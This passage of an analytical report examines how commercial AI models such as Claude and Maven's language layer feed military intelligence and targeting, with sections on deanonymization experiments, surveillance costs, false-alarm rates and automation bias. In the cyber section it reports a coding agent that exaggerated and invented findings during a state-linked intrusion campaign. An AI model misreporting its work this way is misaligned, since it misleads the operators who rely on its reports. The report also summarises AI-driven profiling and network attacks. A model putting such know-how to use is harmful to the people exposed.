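# National-security risks when one commercial AI system gathers intelligence and supports military command

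## What general AI models do in intelligence and military command

A general AI model is a computer program that a company trains on very large amounts of text, code and often images, and that can do many kinds of work. The same model can translate a radio intercept, summarise a hundred reports, look for a flaw in a piece of software and draft a plan. The most capable models at any given time are called frontier models. They usually belong to private companies, including Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (the models behind ChatGPT), Google (Gemini) and Elon Musk's xAI (Grok). A model consists of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. The company keeps them in a file, and anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model.

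Armed forces and intelligence services now use these models in daily work. In the best-documented case, the United States Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) has had Claude on classified networks since late 2024 and began replacing it in 2026.

### From a report to an order

Intelligence services describe their work as a cycle. Someone sets a question, collectors gather information, specialists process it into a usable form, analysts judge what it means, and the result goes to the decision-maker. Making that decision is part of command and control, which means exercising authority over forces by knowing the situation, deciding what to do, giving orders and checking that subordinates carry them out.

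In an invented example, a brigade commander wants to know whether the enemy will cross a river at a certain bridge. A drone films the bridge while a listening post records radio traffic nearby. Software marks the vehicles in the video, and a linguist translates the radio calls. An analyst counts eleven trucks, up from four the day before, and considers this alongside an intercepted request for fuel. The analyst reports that a crossing within a day is likely, though the trucks could be a feint. Everything up to this point is intelligence. The commander's staff then puts the report on a map with the brigade's own units and works out options, such as blocking the road on the near bank, shelling the approach, or waiting. The commander chooses to block the road. The staff writes the order, a company moves and reports that it is in position, and the drone films the bridge again to show what has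 changed, which usually raises a new question.

A language model (a general model that works mainly with text) can help with nearly every step. It can translate the calls, compare today's report with last week's, draft the options and put the order into the right format. The commander keeps the authority to give the order, at least formally.

Parts of the chain already run this way. The Marine Corps has replaced its manual procedure for filing situation reports with an application in the Maven Smart System (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). The American military uses Maven, a software platform from the data company Palantir, to combine sensor data, identify targets and plan strikes. In MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, an Army captain whose team builds AI tools alongside units said that one of them cut a reporting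 process from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. The figure comes from the tool's builder, and the users were a task force for the football World Cup, so it is better evidence about paperwork than about battle, though much of command is paperwork.

### The layers of a military AI system

"The AI" in a headquarters is a stack of at least four components that tend to have different owners, though people speak of it as one product from one company.

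| Layer | What it contains | Typical owner |
|---|---|---|
| Data and sensors | Drone video, satellite images, intercepts, maps, reports from units | The state, which also buys commercial imagery and data |
| Cloud | The computers and storage on which everything else runs | A cloud company such as Amazon or Google, sometimes the state |
| Platform | Software that joins the data, shows it on one screen and passes tasks between users | A contractor such as Palantir, with a licence for the state |
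| Model | The weights that turn a question and some data into an answer | The company that trained the model |

According to Anthropic and Palantir's November 2024 partnership announcement, Claude ran inside Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform, which connects language models to a customer's data. An Amazon service ran the model, and the whole system sat in a Palantir computing environment, supported by Amazon, with government accreditation for secret material, so an analyst using it relied on all three companies.

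The language model is also a smaller part of Maven than the headlines of 2026 might suggest. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes two kinds of AI in the platform. Computer-vision models, which developers often train on specialised military imagery, find objects in drone or satellite pictures and mark them with yellow boxes. Language models sit in Palantir's AI layer, where they answer questions about uploaded documents, act as assistants that work with an organisation's own data, or form part of small tools that staff can build without writing code. Without Claude, Maven would still have its map, the yellow boxes and its data feeds (179 of them in 2024 at Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East).

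Sources conflict on who owns the platform layer. Toh and Mullins (2026) write in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that Palantir owns Maven and licenses it to the military, although taxpayers funded its development. A Marine Corps message, as reported in The Vanguard USA's *Marine Corps expands Maven Smart System to all echelons*, describes Maven as government-owned and contractor-operated, with data and interfaces that belong to the Pentagon. Both accounts may be partly right. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran the project, bought software on the principle that the vendor keeps its core platform and the customer owns what it configures on top. If that principle still governs the contracts, the Pentagon owns its data and the logic specific to Maven, but probably could not run that logic in its present form without Palantir's core platform.

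Other states separate the layers more explicitly. TechRadar's *Palantir signs another major government defense deal* reports that Poland agreed in 2026 to pay about $300 million over five years for Maven, and that its defence minister insisted the keys, servers and information would stay exclusively with the Polish military. Poland will thus hold the lower layers, while an American company supplies the software above them.

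### How a commercial model reaches a classified network

The Pentagon assigns cloud services an Impact Level based on how sensitive the data on them may be. Level 5 covers controlled unclassified information, which is not secret but is not meant for the public. Level 6 covers information classified up to "secret", one step below top secret, according to the security-news site OODA Loop. When Claude arrived, the Defense Information Systems Agency, which manages the Pentagon's networks, had accredited only a limited number of companies for Level 6. Palantir and Amazon were among them, and Anthropic gained access through those two companies.

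A classified network has no open link to a model company's public servers, so a copy of the model has to run inside the accredited cloud. Engineers also have to connect it to the platform and the existing security controls. These requirements narrow the choice of models. Palantir's commercial customers can pick a language model from a catalogue, but CSIS found that few are available on classified networks. When Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, wanted to move away from Anthropic, he said the work of integration kept him from simply switching to other models.

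Preparing a commercial model for military use can take months even below the secret level. Work on a version of ChatGPT for controlled unclassified information began in February 2026, and an OpenAI official expected it to be ready in early July, according to Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). It opened on 31 August, roughly half a year after work began, even though hundreds of millions of people could already use ChatGPT at home and this version did not have to meet the extra demands of a secret network.

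A government version of a commercial chatbot may look much like the public one to its users, but it handles their data differently. Neowin's *OpenAI to deploy custom ChatGPT version for US military* reports that OpenAI undertook to keep whatever personnel enter into the military version inside the government's environment and not to train its public or commercial models on it. The model can also behave differently. A public model may refuse to work with a document that carries classification markings, which is a sensible default for the public but prevents an intelligence officer from using it for such work. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025) introduced versions that refuse less often when handling classified material and do better with the languages, intelligence documents and cybersecurity data that matter to these customers. Only people who work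 in classified environments can use them. By Anthropic's own account, these versions went through the same safety testing as its other models. A government version is still the company's model, which the state can use on terms set out in a contract.

### From Project Maven to GenAI.mil

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017 to bring commercial machine learning into military intelligence. Drones over Iraq and Afghanistan had filmed far more video than analysts could watch, and some of the footage went entirely unseen. The project therefore began with computer vision software that would pick out vehicles and people so that analysts could focus on the relevant footage.

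Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after thousands of its employees protested against the work. This was an early case of a supplier choosing to leave a military AI programme. The Pentagon soon replaced Google with Palantir, but the programme was then a young image-recognition effort, and headquarters did not yet use it to run their operations.

Project Maven grew into a platform under Palantir. A five-year contract in May 2024 was to extend the Maven Smart System to thousands of users at five combatant commands (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). These commands are the joint headquarters that direct American forces in a region or a field such as space. Language models were added to the image recognition at about this time. Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon announced their partnership that November, and in June 2025 Anthropic presented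 the Claude Gov models, which agencies were already using. In March 2026 the deputy secretary of defence, Steve Feinberg, ordered that Maven become a program of record, a formally approved programme with its own place in the budget.

GenAI.mil differs from Maven in origin and purpose, though the two are easily confused. It is a portal through which Pentagon staff can use commercial chatbots for unclassified work. The War Department opened it on 9 December 2025 with Google's Gemini, certified for Impact Level 5, and offered it to some three million service members, civilians and contractors (War Department, 2025). ChatGPT and Grok joined on 31 August 2026. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials had also planned to add Claude, but a dispute over limits on military use prevented this. The Pentagon intended ChatGPT for planning,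 policy, logistics and administration, so its presence on GenAI.mil does not by itself mean that it helps to choose targets.

Both systems have spread quickly. Maven reportedly had some 20,000 users in May 2025, and a Pentagon official put the number above 100,000 in September 2026 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Another official said GenAI.mil drew more than two million users in one week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). These counts are a poor guide to dependence, because someone who once asked a chatbot about a travel form counts as a user even if they could do without it.

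### Three kinds of concentration

The worry that too much depends on "one AI system" can refer to several different arrangements, which go wrong in different ways and need different remedies.

Using one AI system can mean that many functions run through one model. If the same model translates an intercept, drafts the assessment and proposes the response, a flaw in it can show up at every step. Functions can also be combined in one platform while the underlying models stay separate, which is much of what has happened with Maven. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" systems for analysing data. We can't tell from that figure how many of the tasks now depend on a language model, let alone on the same one.

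"One commercial AI system" can mean that many agencies rely on one supplier. This shared dependence is a greater danger than any single wrong answer, because if the supplier fails, leaves, or falls out with the government, all the agencies are affected at about the same time. Michael described the Pentagon in early 2026 as "single-threaded on one vendor". GenAI.mil has since begun using three suppliers, but for unclassified work, where changing models is easiest.

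It can also mean that only a few people decide who may use the system, what it will refuse, which version runs, and whether anybody keeps a record. Those people may work for the company or for the state. Feinberg's memo moved oversight of Maven, previously split between two bodies, to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. The move had ordinary administrative reasons, and nothing suggests abuse, but it shows that control can become concentrated in one office without a change of supplier.

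Any of these can occur without the others. A ministry could buy models from five companies and let one official set the rules for all of them. The companies would compete, but power would still be concentrated. Twenty agencies could share a supplier that sells them only translation. Hiring a second supplier is a reasonable way to reduce dependence on the first, but it doesn't constrain a small group at the top that controls both.

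### A private owner for a state capability

States have long treated intelligence and command as their own functions, unlike services such as catering. The American case raises the question of what happens when a private company owns a capability that states regard as theirs. After the break with Anthropic, Michael said that military rules and policies cannot be "in the hands of one private company".

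Private firms have built American weapons since the country's founding. Toh and Mullins trace the present dependence on them to a shift that began by the end of the 1970s, when the government increasingly outsourced the development of technology and let its own capacity shrink. They see AI as the latest stage of this shift, and the withdrawal of any one company as a symptom of it. But an AI model differs from most earlier purchases in how much control the supplier keeps. A howitzer's manufacturer has no say in what an army fires it at, whereas a model's supplier partly determines what the model refuses to do and how it frames its answers, and the military mostly rents access to it.

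*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) defines "decision sovereignty" as a state's control over six matters: which outputs may inform which actions, which model handles which task, which version runs, what the system refuses, what records it keeps, and who gives final approval. Wei and Shu point out that a state can keep final approval and still lose control of most of the others. For example, an officer might approve every strike, but from a list of options that a supplier's model has drawn up under the supplier's restrictions. The paper is an argument about design. It reports no experiment and does not measure how much of this control any military has lost. It also assumes that control is safest with the state, which someone who fears what a government might do with these systems has no reason to accept.

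## How one model can collect and search intelligence

States tolerate a supplier's influence over these systems largely because a general model can do work they have never had enough people to do. Intelligence services have long collected more than they could read. In an essay for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a think tank, Elly Rostoum imagines a linguist who understands all 22 dialects of Arabic and works at the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency that intercepts communications. Such linguists would be so rare that the NSA would save them for its most important targets, and the shortage would limit how widely it listened. Once software handles the dialects, Rostoum argues, the only limits left are computing power and storage.

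Software could translate, transcribe speech and spot tanks in photographs well before language models arrived, but each program did one job, and specialists carried the results from one to the next. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey of the research, describes the older tools as speeding up single stages, such as collecting web pages or filtering them by keyword. A language model can work out what to search for, pull names and places from ordinary prose, combine the sources and draft a report. An analyst can also ask it questions that no tool was built to answer, such as which officers at a base complained about their pay and later travelled abroad. The same model can translate the complaints and check them against travel records.

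A specialised program may still do its one job better than a general model, which is presumably why Maven keeps separate computer-vision models. The survey found that the field largely lacks standard tests and comparisons with human analysts, so it is hard to say how well general models do the whole job.

### From scattered traces to one person

Suppose an intelligence service wants to know who maintains the submarines at a foreign naval base. Every type of data in this hypothetical example exists.

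1. A data broker sells location records from phone apps. They carry a device number and no name. One phone spends its nights in a block of flats and its weekdays at the dockyard.
2. On a local forum, someone using a nickname complains about overtime and a broken lift. The model reads several years of these posts in the original language and infers an age, a trade and a part of town.
3. A listening post has recorded a call about a late delivery of pump seals. The model transcribes and translates it, and one speaker addresses the other by the nickname from the forum.
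4. Satellite images show a submarine leaving dry dock. The phone's long days at the yard end that week, and so do the complaints about overtime.
5. A technical college's online newsletter congratulates a former student, known by the same nickname, on his job at the yard. It prints his full name.

The service now has the man's name, address, routine and grievance, which is enough to decide whether to approach him or break into his phone. A team with a linguist and an imagery analyst could have done the same for a few people, but a model would let the service try this on everyone who works at the yard.

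The profile is only as reliable as the links between the sources. If each of four links is 90% likely to be right, and errors are independent, the chance that all four are right is about 66%. If the nickname belongs to two different men, the finished profile will read just as smoothly as a correct one.

### What experiments have found

*Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI agent with human experts at profiling people. An agent is a model that can use tools such as web search and decide on its own next step. Thirty computer scientists agreed to be the targets, and the agent started with only their names and employers. Running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, it found about 96 facts per person, of which 93% were correct. The human experts found about 15, all correct. The researchers put the agent's cost below $3 a person.

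The agent in this version was slightly slower than the humans, taking about 21 minutes per person against their 18, although a version running on GPT-4o found 70 facts in about five minutes. It covered much more than the humans did for very little money, but each profile contained roughly seven false statements. These aren't marked, so an analyst who needs to rely on the profile has to check all 96 statements. The targets were academics, who are unusually easy to profile because their public records are orderly. The researchers chose them for that reason, to see how bad the exposure could get.

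Putting a name to an anonymous account is a harder task. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) describes several tests of it, including one on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, so the right answers were known. After a model removed names and other direct identifiers, an agent with web access tried to identify each person. It named 226 correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, and mostly gave no answer for the others. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

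In a larger test, the researchers tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the right accounts in a pool of about 89,000. When set to answer only if it was very sure, so that 99% of its matches were correct, the system found 45% of the accounts, while an older statistical method found 0.1%. Lermen and colleagues argue that the hours an investigator needed to identify someone used to protect most people, and that this protection has gone. They don't claim that the models notice anything a skilled investigator would miss. They also concede that people who publish a link to their real name weren't trying very hard to hide, so the success rate against careful users is probably lower.

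By the end of 2026, a model could sometimes identify a writer without searching. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave models a single piece of writing, with no web access and no list of candidates, and asked who wrote it. Claude Fable 5.2 correctly named the author of 55% of 15,000 anonymous reviews for a 2020 machine-learning conference, none of which had been public. It also gave the correct username for 69% of comments by very active Reddit users. When its stated confidence was 25% or more, it was right 87% of the time.

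The model's ability to identify a writer depends on how much of that person's writing it has probably seen in training. Claude Opus 5.5 did not name the writer of any of 91 stories by unknown writers, and it named the writer of fewer than 2% of the texts by people it said it did not know. In intelligence work, the ability therefore exposes academics, journalists and officials who say a lot in public, while a trained agent who has published nothing remains about as anonymous as before.

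*Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024) warned that personal data inside commercial models links ordinary online life to surveillance systems and target lists, and that rival states could exploit the same models. It suggested keeping personal data out of the training material. The experiments support this argument only in part. In the test by Chen and colleagues, models without web search got almost nothing right about the thirty academics, so the results there depended on access to the open web. The authorship results suggest that newer models do contain usable information about particular people, at least those who write a lot, and deleting their posts after training doesn't remove that information from the model.

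### The price of reading everyone

Suppliers charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word. The daily cost of having a model read a population's messages is therefore

people × tokens per person per day × price per token.

Reading 10,000 tokens a day, or about 7,500 English words, for each of 100 million people would mean processing a trillion tokens a day. At $0.10 per million tokens, that would cost $100,000 a day.

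Actual list prices are higher. *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* (2026) lists early-2026 prices of $0.25 per million input tokens for OpenAI's small model GPT-5-mini and $0.28 for DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model. The blogger thezvi gives $8 for a frontier model in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

| Model | Price per million input tokens | Cost per day | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
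| Illustration | $0.10 | $100,000 | $37 million |
| GPT-5-mini | $0.25 | $250,000 | $91 million |
| DeepSeek V3 | $0.28 | $280,000 | $102 million |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $8 million | $2.9 billion |

Rostoum writes that the cost of watching one more person approaches zero. On these figures, it is about a quarter of a cent a day with the cheap models and eight cents with the expensive one. A cheap model can also find nearly as much as an expensive one. The same price comparison tested models on records of computer break-ins. DeepSeek V3 found 89% of the relevant evidence, while Claude Sonnet 4 found 94% at fifteen times the cost. GPT-5-mini found only 64%.

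This sum covers only the cost of having the model read the messages. A state would also have to obtain and store them, transcribe speech and pay people to act on the results. The model's answers cost extra, and a 200-token note on each person would add about $8,000 a day with DeepSeek V3 or $800,000 with Fable 5.2. A secure government cloud may not have the capacity to process a trillion tokens a day. However, list prices include the supplier's profit, so a state running an open model on its own machines might pay less.

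Reading one day's messages also takes much less work than building a profile. The agent that profiled the thirty academics used about 565,000 tokens per person, more than fifty times what the earlier estimate allowed. At up to $3 each, profiling 100 million people once would cost as much as $300 million. It would be cheaper to skim everyone's messages and profile only the people who look suspicious, but this works only if the skimming identifies the right people.

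### Why most alarms are false

Suppose 1,000 of the 100 million people are real targets, such as members of a hidden network. Assume, generously, that the model detects 99% of them and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else.

It then flags 990 of the 1,000 real targets. It also flags 0.1% of the other 99,999,000 people, which is about 100,000. Of roughly 101,000 people on the list, 990 belong there, so 99% of those flagged are innocent. The general formula is

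share of alarms that are correct = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f),

where π is the share of real targets in the population, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. When π is tiny, f decides almost everything. For even half of the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 100,000.

Experiments show the same trade-off. Lermen and colleagues calculated that if only one account in 10,000 had a match, their system could be right in 90% of its answers but would find only about 9% of the true matches. *Whisper Leak* (2025), a study of how an eavesdropper can guess the topic of encrypted chatbot conversations from their traffic, projected results for one sensitive conversation among 10,000 others. For 17 of the models studied, the eavesdropper could avoid false alarms almost entirely but would miss 80 to 95% of the conversations being sought. Targets in the example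 above are ten times rarer than in either of these projections.

The list could still be useful, because someone on it is about a thousand times more likely to be a target than someone picked at random, and intelligence services have always worked from weak leads. A second test could also narrow the list. If it had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent, it would leave about 980 real targets and 100 innocent people. But the errors are unlikely to be independent when the same model reads the same messages, because whatever misled it the first time is still there. Human review avoids some of this problem but is slow, so the shortage of analysts would again be a constraint. At the 18 minutes per person that human experts needed in the profiling experiment, reviewing 101,000 people would take about 30,000 hours, or one working day for nearly 4,000 analysts.

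Identification experiments also test the model on easier questions than most intelligence work does. An account either belongs to a certain person or doesn't, and a researcher can check. Whether somebody intends to join an attack may not be settled yet, and an intelligence service has few confirmed cases from which to measure a detection rate, so a figure like 99% would be partly guesswork. An error rate that is tolerable in a list of leads can be disastrous if officials treat it as a list of people to arrest or strike. Surveillance law, covered in the section on public oversight, sets some of the limits on that step.

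### Breaking into networks

Intelligence services have to break into other people's computers to get much of the information they want, because they can't buy it or intercept it from radio transmissions. A model that finds flaws in software can therefore be used to collect intelligence, and the same model can then translate and sort the stolen material.

Government tests show that AI models are quickly getting better at simulated cyberattacks. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) summarises results that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published in March 2026. Over eighteen months, the best public models went from almost no progress in a simulated attack on a company to completing more than half of it, at about £65 per full attempt, though none finished. In July, the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart reported on a 32-step attack on a simulated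 corporate network, which takes a human expert about 20 hours. The leading American models reached step 28.5 on average, and the strongest completed the attack in six or seven of ten attempts. Kimi K3, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts.

The simulated network was weakly defended, and the testers had switched off the American models' safeguards. An ordinary customer would get less out of the models, but an intelligence service with its own contract terms might get as much. The British centre also noted that attacks by current models tend to be fairly easy to detect. This is a bigger problem for spies, who usually want to stay in a network for months, than for criminals, who may have taken the money and left before anyone notices.

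In the best-known real case, which Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, a group it linked to the Chinese state used Anthropic's coding agent against about thirty organisations. The agent did an estimated 80 to 90% of the hands-on work, and a small number of the break-ins succeeded. But it also exaggerated its findings and invented some, so the operators had to check them. An invented document is a more serious problem for an intelligence service than an invented password, which only wastes time, because the document could end up in a report to a minister. Woodward and Rogoyski add that the campaigns seen so far relied on familiar failings such as unpatched software and default passwords.

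Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic introduced in spring 2026, appeared to go further. Anthropic said the model found critical flaws in every major operating system and web browser on its own. The Decoder's *The NSA is using Anthropic's most powerful AI model Mythos* reports that Anthropic called the model too dangerous for general release and limited it to about 40 organisations in a programme called Project Glasswing. Some observers doubted this explanation, since calling a product too dangerous to sell also advertises it.

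The NSA was among the users of Mythos, although it belongs to the Pentagon, which was then trying to drop Anthropic as a supplier. British intelligence services had access through the AI Security Institute. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* relays a Financial Times report that the NSA was using Mythos for offensive operations and that the model could be used to break into networks in China or Iran. By then Anthropic had widened access to 150 organisations in 15 countries. These accounts rest largely on unnamed sources, and none describes what the NSA obtained with the model. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that parts of the agency lost access to the successor model in June.

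The two-tier arrangement has lasted. In November 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 to selected partners and Fable 5.2 to the public. Both come from the same underlying model, according to TecnoAndroid's *Claude Mythos 5.2 scova più bug*. The public version blocks high-risk work, such as writing code to exploit a flaw, and passes those requests to an older model. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the "Critical" level for cyber risk, the highest on its own scale, and it also reserved the full cyber capabilities for a small group of testers. OpenAI assigned the rating itself, so it can't be compared with the government test scores. In both cases, a private company holds a capability of great interest to intelligence services and chooses who else may use it.

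Codebreaking may be the next concern, since intelligence services also store encrypted messages that they can't yet read. In December 2026 the NSA and other American agencies issued a joint statement on recent advances in cryptography, and large technology companies joined the government in urging a rapid move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers. In *AI #197*, thezvi thought the situation was still unclear, and it is too early to say whether general models will be able to decrypt old intercepts.

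### What the supplier may learn

An intelligence service's questions are secret, as well as the information it holds. If an analyst asks about one harbour twenty times in a week, anyone who sees those questions learns where the government is looking and what it doesn't yet know.

How much a supplier can see depends on where the model runs. A copy inside a classified cloud need not send anything back to the supplier, but the supplier's employees may still learn a good deal. Anthropic reportedly placed about half a dozen engineers at the NSA to adapt Mythos and support its use. They almost certainly needed some idea of what the agency wanted from the model, though it is unclear whether they took part in live operations. If the model runs on the supplier's own servers, the supplier may be able to read the queries unless the contract and the technical design prevent it. An outsider may also learn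 something, because *Whisper Leak* describes a form of eavesdropping that needs only the encrypted traffic between a user and a chatbot.

Information about software flaws is even more sensitive. The News International's *Why the US cyber agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that CISA, the American civilian cyber-defence agency, is using Mythos to search government code for serious weaknesses. This is a sensible use, but until those weaknesses are fixed, anyone who can read the model's answers knows where government systems are open to attack.

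A supplier can build a stock of flaws without any government customer by running its own model on widely used software. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that frontier models may already find weaknesses faster than organisations can fix them, so the stock could grow even if the company reports everything promptly. A flaw is most useful for espionage while the software's maker doesn't know about it. None of these reports says that Anthropic has held back a flaw for the NSA. But a company that sells to both defenders and spies has to decide whom to tell first, and outsiders would have trouble finding out what it chose.

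## How one model can speed and shape military command

Once intelligence reports show a possible target, a commander must decide whether to attack it, when and with what. Maven lets a staff do much of this on the same screen that shows the intelligence. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in a talk quoted by CSIS that before Maven, people moved detections from one system to the next by hand.

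### One target, from detection to damage assessment

Suppose a drone films a lorry carrying a missile launcher, parked beside a farm on a hostile coast. This example is invented, but it follows real steps. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) studies how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven through a series of exercises, and its account largely agrees with the CSIS one on the order of events.

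In the first step, which doesn't require a language model, a computer-vision model draws a yellow box around the lorry and labels it. An analyst then confirms or rejects the label.

Maven then shows the lorry on a map with other information about the place, such as last night's radar image, an intercepted call, the positions of friendly units and nearby sites that forces must not hit. With a language model, the analyst can ask in plain English whether launchers have used this farm before. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the agency that handles satellite imagery, told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models can absorb thousands of detections, find patterns in them over time and help analysts interpret what an enemy intends. Interpreting intent is much less like a search, because the launcher may be about to fire, hiding or broken down. The model's guess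 about which is true can influence every later decision.

If the analyst thinks the lorry is worth attacking, they nominate it as a target. The staff fixes its exact location, checks that it is a lawful target and ranks it against the others. A language model could draft the nomination and summarise the evidence for it.

The next step is to pair the target with a weapon. An algorithm proposes aircraft or artillery and ranks them, and the user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. CSIS does not say that this algorithm is a language model, and it need not be one. A language model is more useful for suggesting broader courses of action, such as cutting the coast road.

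The request then goes up the chain of command. A lawyer may advise on whether the likely harm to the farm's residents is excessive, and a commander approves, delays or refuses the strike. (The section on public oversight covers Pentagon Directive 3000.09, which deals with human judgment over autonomous weapons.) If the commander approves, a user sends the order from Maven and watches the result through the drone's camera. Analysts judge whether the launcher was destroyed and file an assessment. A model can draft the assessment too, and if it wrongly records the launcher as destroyed, people may stop looking for it.

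So a person decides at least four times: on the label, the nomination, the weapon and the strike. It is harder to know how much thought goes into each decision. At a Palantir conference in March 2026, Stanley described selecting a target as "Left click, right click, left click." A later investigator could learn from a click that somebody approved, but very little about what that person considered.

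### How much faster it is

Much of the gain in speed comes from spending less time gathering data. Drew Cukor, Project Maven's first director, said in an interview that before these tools his people spent about 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. That is an impression, but if it is even roughly right, tools that gather the data could make a staff many times faster even if analysis took just as long.

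The best-known figure comes from the exercises, where Probasco reports that about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of the American targeting cell in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 staff. Her team interviewed participants and watched one of the development exercises, so the comparison is more than a sales claim. However, an exercise has practice targets and no enemy trying to deceive anyone, and the study does not publish the measurements behind the comparison. It also covers a period before Claude reached classified networks, so Claude did not contribute to the reported reduction in staff.

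Joe O'Callaghan, the now-retired colonel who led the work at the corps, made a more modest claim about his own project on a podcast. He said that Maven let a staff plan an operation on the scale of the Iraq War with a tenth of the people, according to Hvylya's *Palantir's Maven System Plans Iraq-Scale Operations With a Fraction of the Staff*, which relays The Economist.

CSIS says Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, or about one every 86 seconds. It calls this ten times what was possible before but does not explain how it arrived at the earlier rate. An opening attack can also use target lists that staffs have spent months preparing, and the total depends on how many aircraft and missiles are available. More importantly, the figure does not measure how many of the targets were the right ones.

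How much a language model adds is even harder to determine. An anonymous official told Manson that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. Combined, those gains would be fiftyfold, but CSIS claims only a tenfold gain for the opening day in Iran. The official may have exaggerated, or finding targets may no longer have been the bottleneck. Croxton provides some support for the second explanation, reporting that the war exposed the need for a better way to plan operations against a 90-day picture of the munitions in stock.

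### What is known about Iran, Venezuela and Minab

Bloomberg (2026) reported that Maven, with Claude integrated into it, was widely used in operations against Iran. CSIS also cites reports that the military used Claude, through an unspecified Palantir system, in the capture of Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro in early 2026. These accounts are fairly good evidence that Claude was used, but they don't establish what it did. The reports on the Venezuela raid are as consistent with Claude translating captured papers as with it helping to plan the operation.

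Early in the war, a strike hit a girls' primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian authorities said that more than 100 people died, most of them children. Nobody has publicly confirmed that Claude had any part in selecting the target. Maven's wide use in the campaign doesn't show that Claude was involved, because a target can enter the system from an old list that no language model has processed, and a person or an image model can also mislabel a building.

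A military can strike a school by mistake even if its AI makes no error. Kamien (2026), in *The U.S. Military Risks Letting Contractors Define How It Sees the Battlefield*, gives a hypothetical example, without naming Minab, of a database that still lists a building as a military facility after it has become an elementary school. Every later step could then work as designed. The algorithm would pair the building with a suitable weapon, a language model would accurately summarize the false record, and the commander would approve a strike that looked lawful. Kamien proposes giving each such label an expiry date, after which nobody could use it for a strike without rechecking it. A faster system needs this more because it leaves people less time to remember that the building has changed.

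### Whether reviewers catch mistakes

People who check a machine's output can miss its errors, yet commanders point to these checks when others worry about machine error. In a 1999 experiment by the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues, volunteers did a simulated flight task with or without a computer aid that was usually right. Those without the aid monitored the instruments better. Those with it missed events that it failed to point out and sometimes followed its advice when reliable instruments contradicted it, a pattern psychologists call automation bias.

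In March 2003, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members, after the battery's software classified the jet as an enemy missile. The operators had very little time to decide, and the British inquiry noted that Patriot crews were trained to react quickly and to trust the system.

Neither case involved a language model, which can give reasons for its advice. Those reasons might help a reviewer spot a bad argument, or they might just make the advice more persuasive. In *The Agentic Database and Military Command*, Annett and Giordano (2025) argue that even a perfect record of the data behind a recommendation would not tell a commander whether the action is justified. Their opinion essay does not test how officers respond to such records, but the distinction between recording the data and justifying the action is sound. For example, a model can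 cite five real reports on the lorry but omit the family living in the farmhouse.

There seems to be no public measurement of how often Maven's users overrule a wrong recommendation. CSIS writes that the platform can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but gives no error rates to support this. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* cites an older comparison, reported by Bloomberg, in which Maven's image recognition was about 60% correct and human analysts were 84% correct. The software has probably improved a lot since then. That may make the reviewer's job harder, because someone who sees one wrong label in a thousand, rather than four in ten, will probably stop looking for them.

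There is also some evidence that users can stay alert to a system's faults. Soldiers told Probasco's team that they had noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed, and had worked with the developers to improve it. But these soldiers had used the system for years and could work directly with its engineers, which won't be true of most people who now use it. Mike Clowser, who leads the training plan for Maven at the Army's centre for command doctrine, said in a 2026 U.S. Army article that the system is arriving so fast that training has to follow as quickly as possible.

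Time is the other constraint. Army leaders told Probasco's team that they hoped to reach 1,000 good decisions an hour, counting decisions to dismiss a target as well as decisions to strike. If a cell of 20 did this, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's attention to cover the label, the evidence, the law and the weapon. A larger staff would have more time for each decision. Staff could use the hours Maven saves to check each target more carefully, but a goal set in decisions per hour encourages them to take on more targets instead.

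### How categories and lists steer a commander

Software can influence a decision well before anybody receives a recommendation, because a command platform must define basic terms, such as what counts as a threat and when a unit is ready to fight. Engineers call this scheme of categories and relations an ontology. Commanders see only its output, such as a red mark on a map or a high place in a queue.

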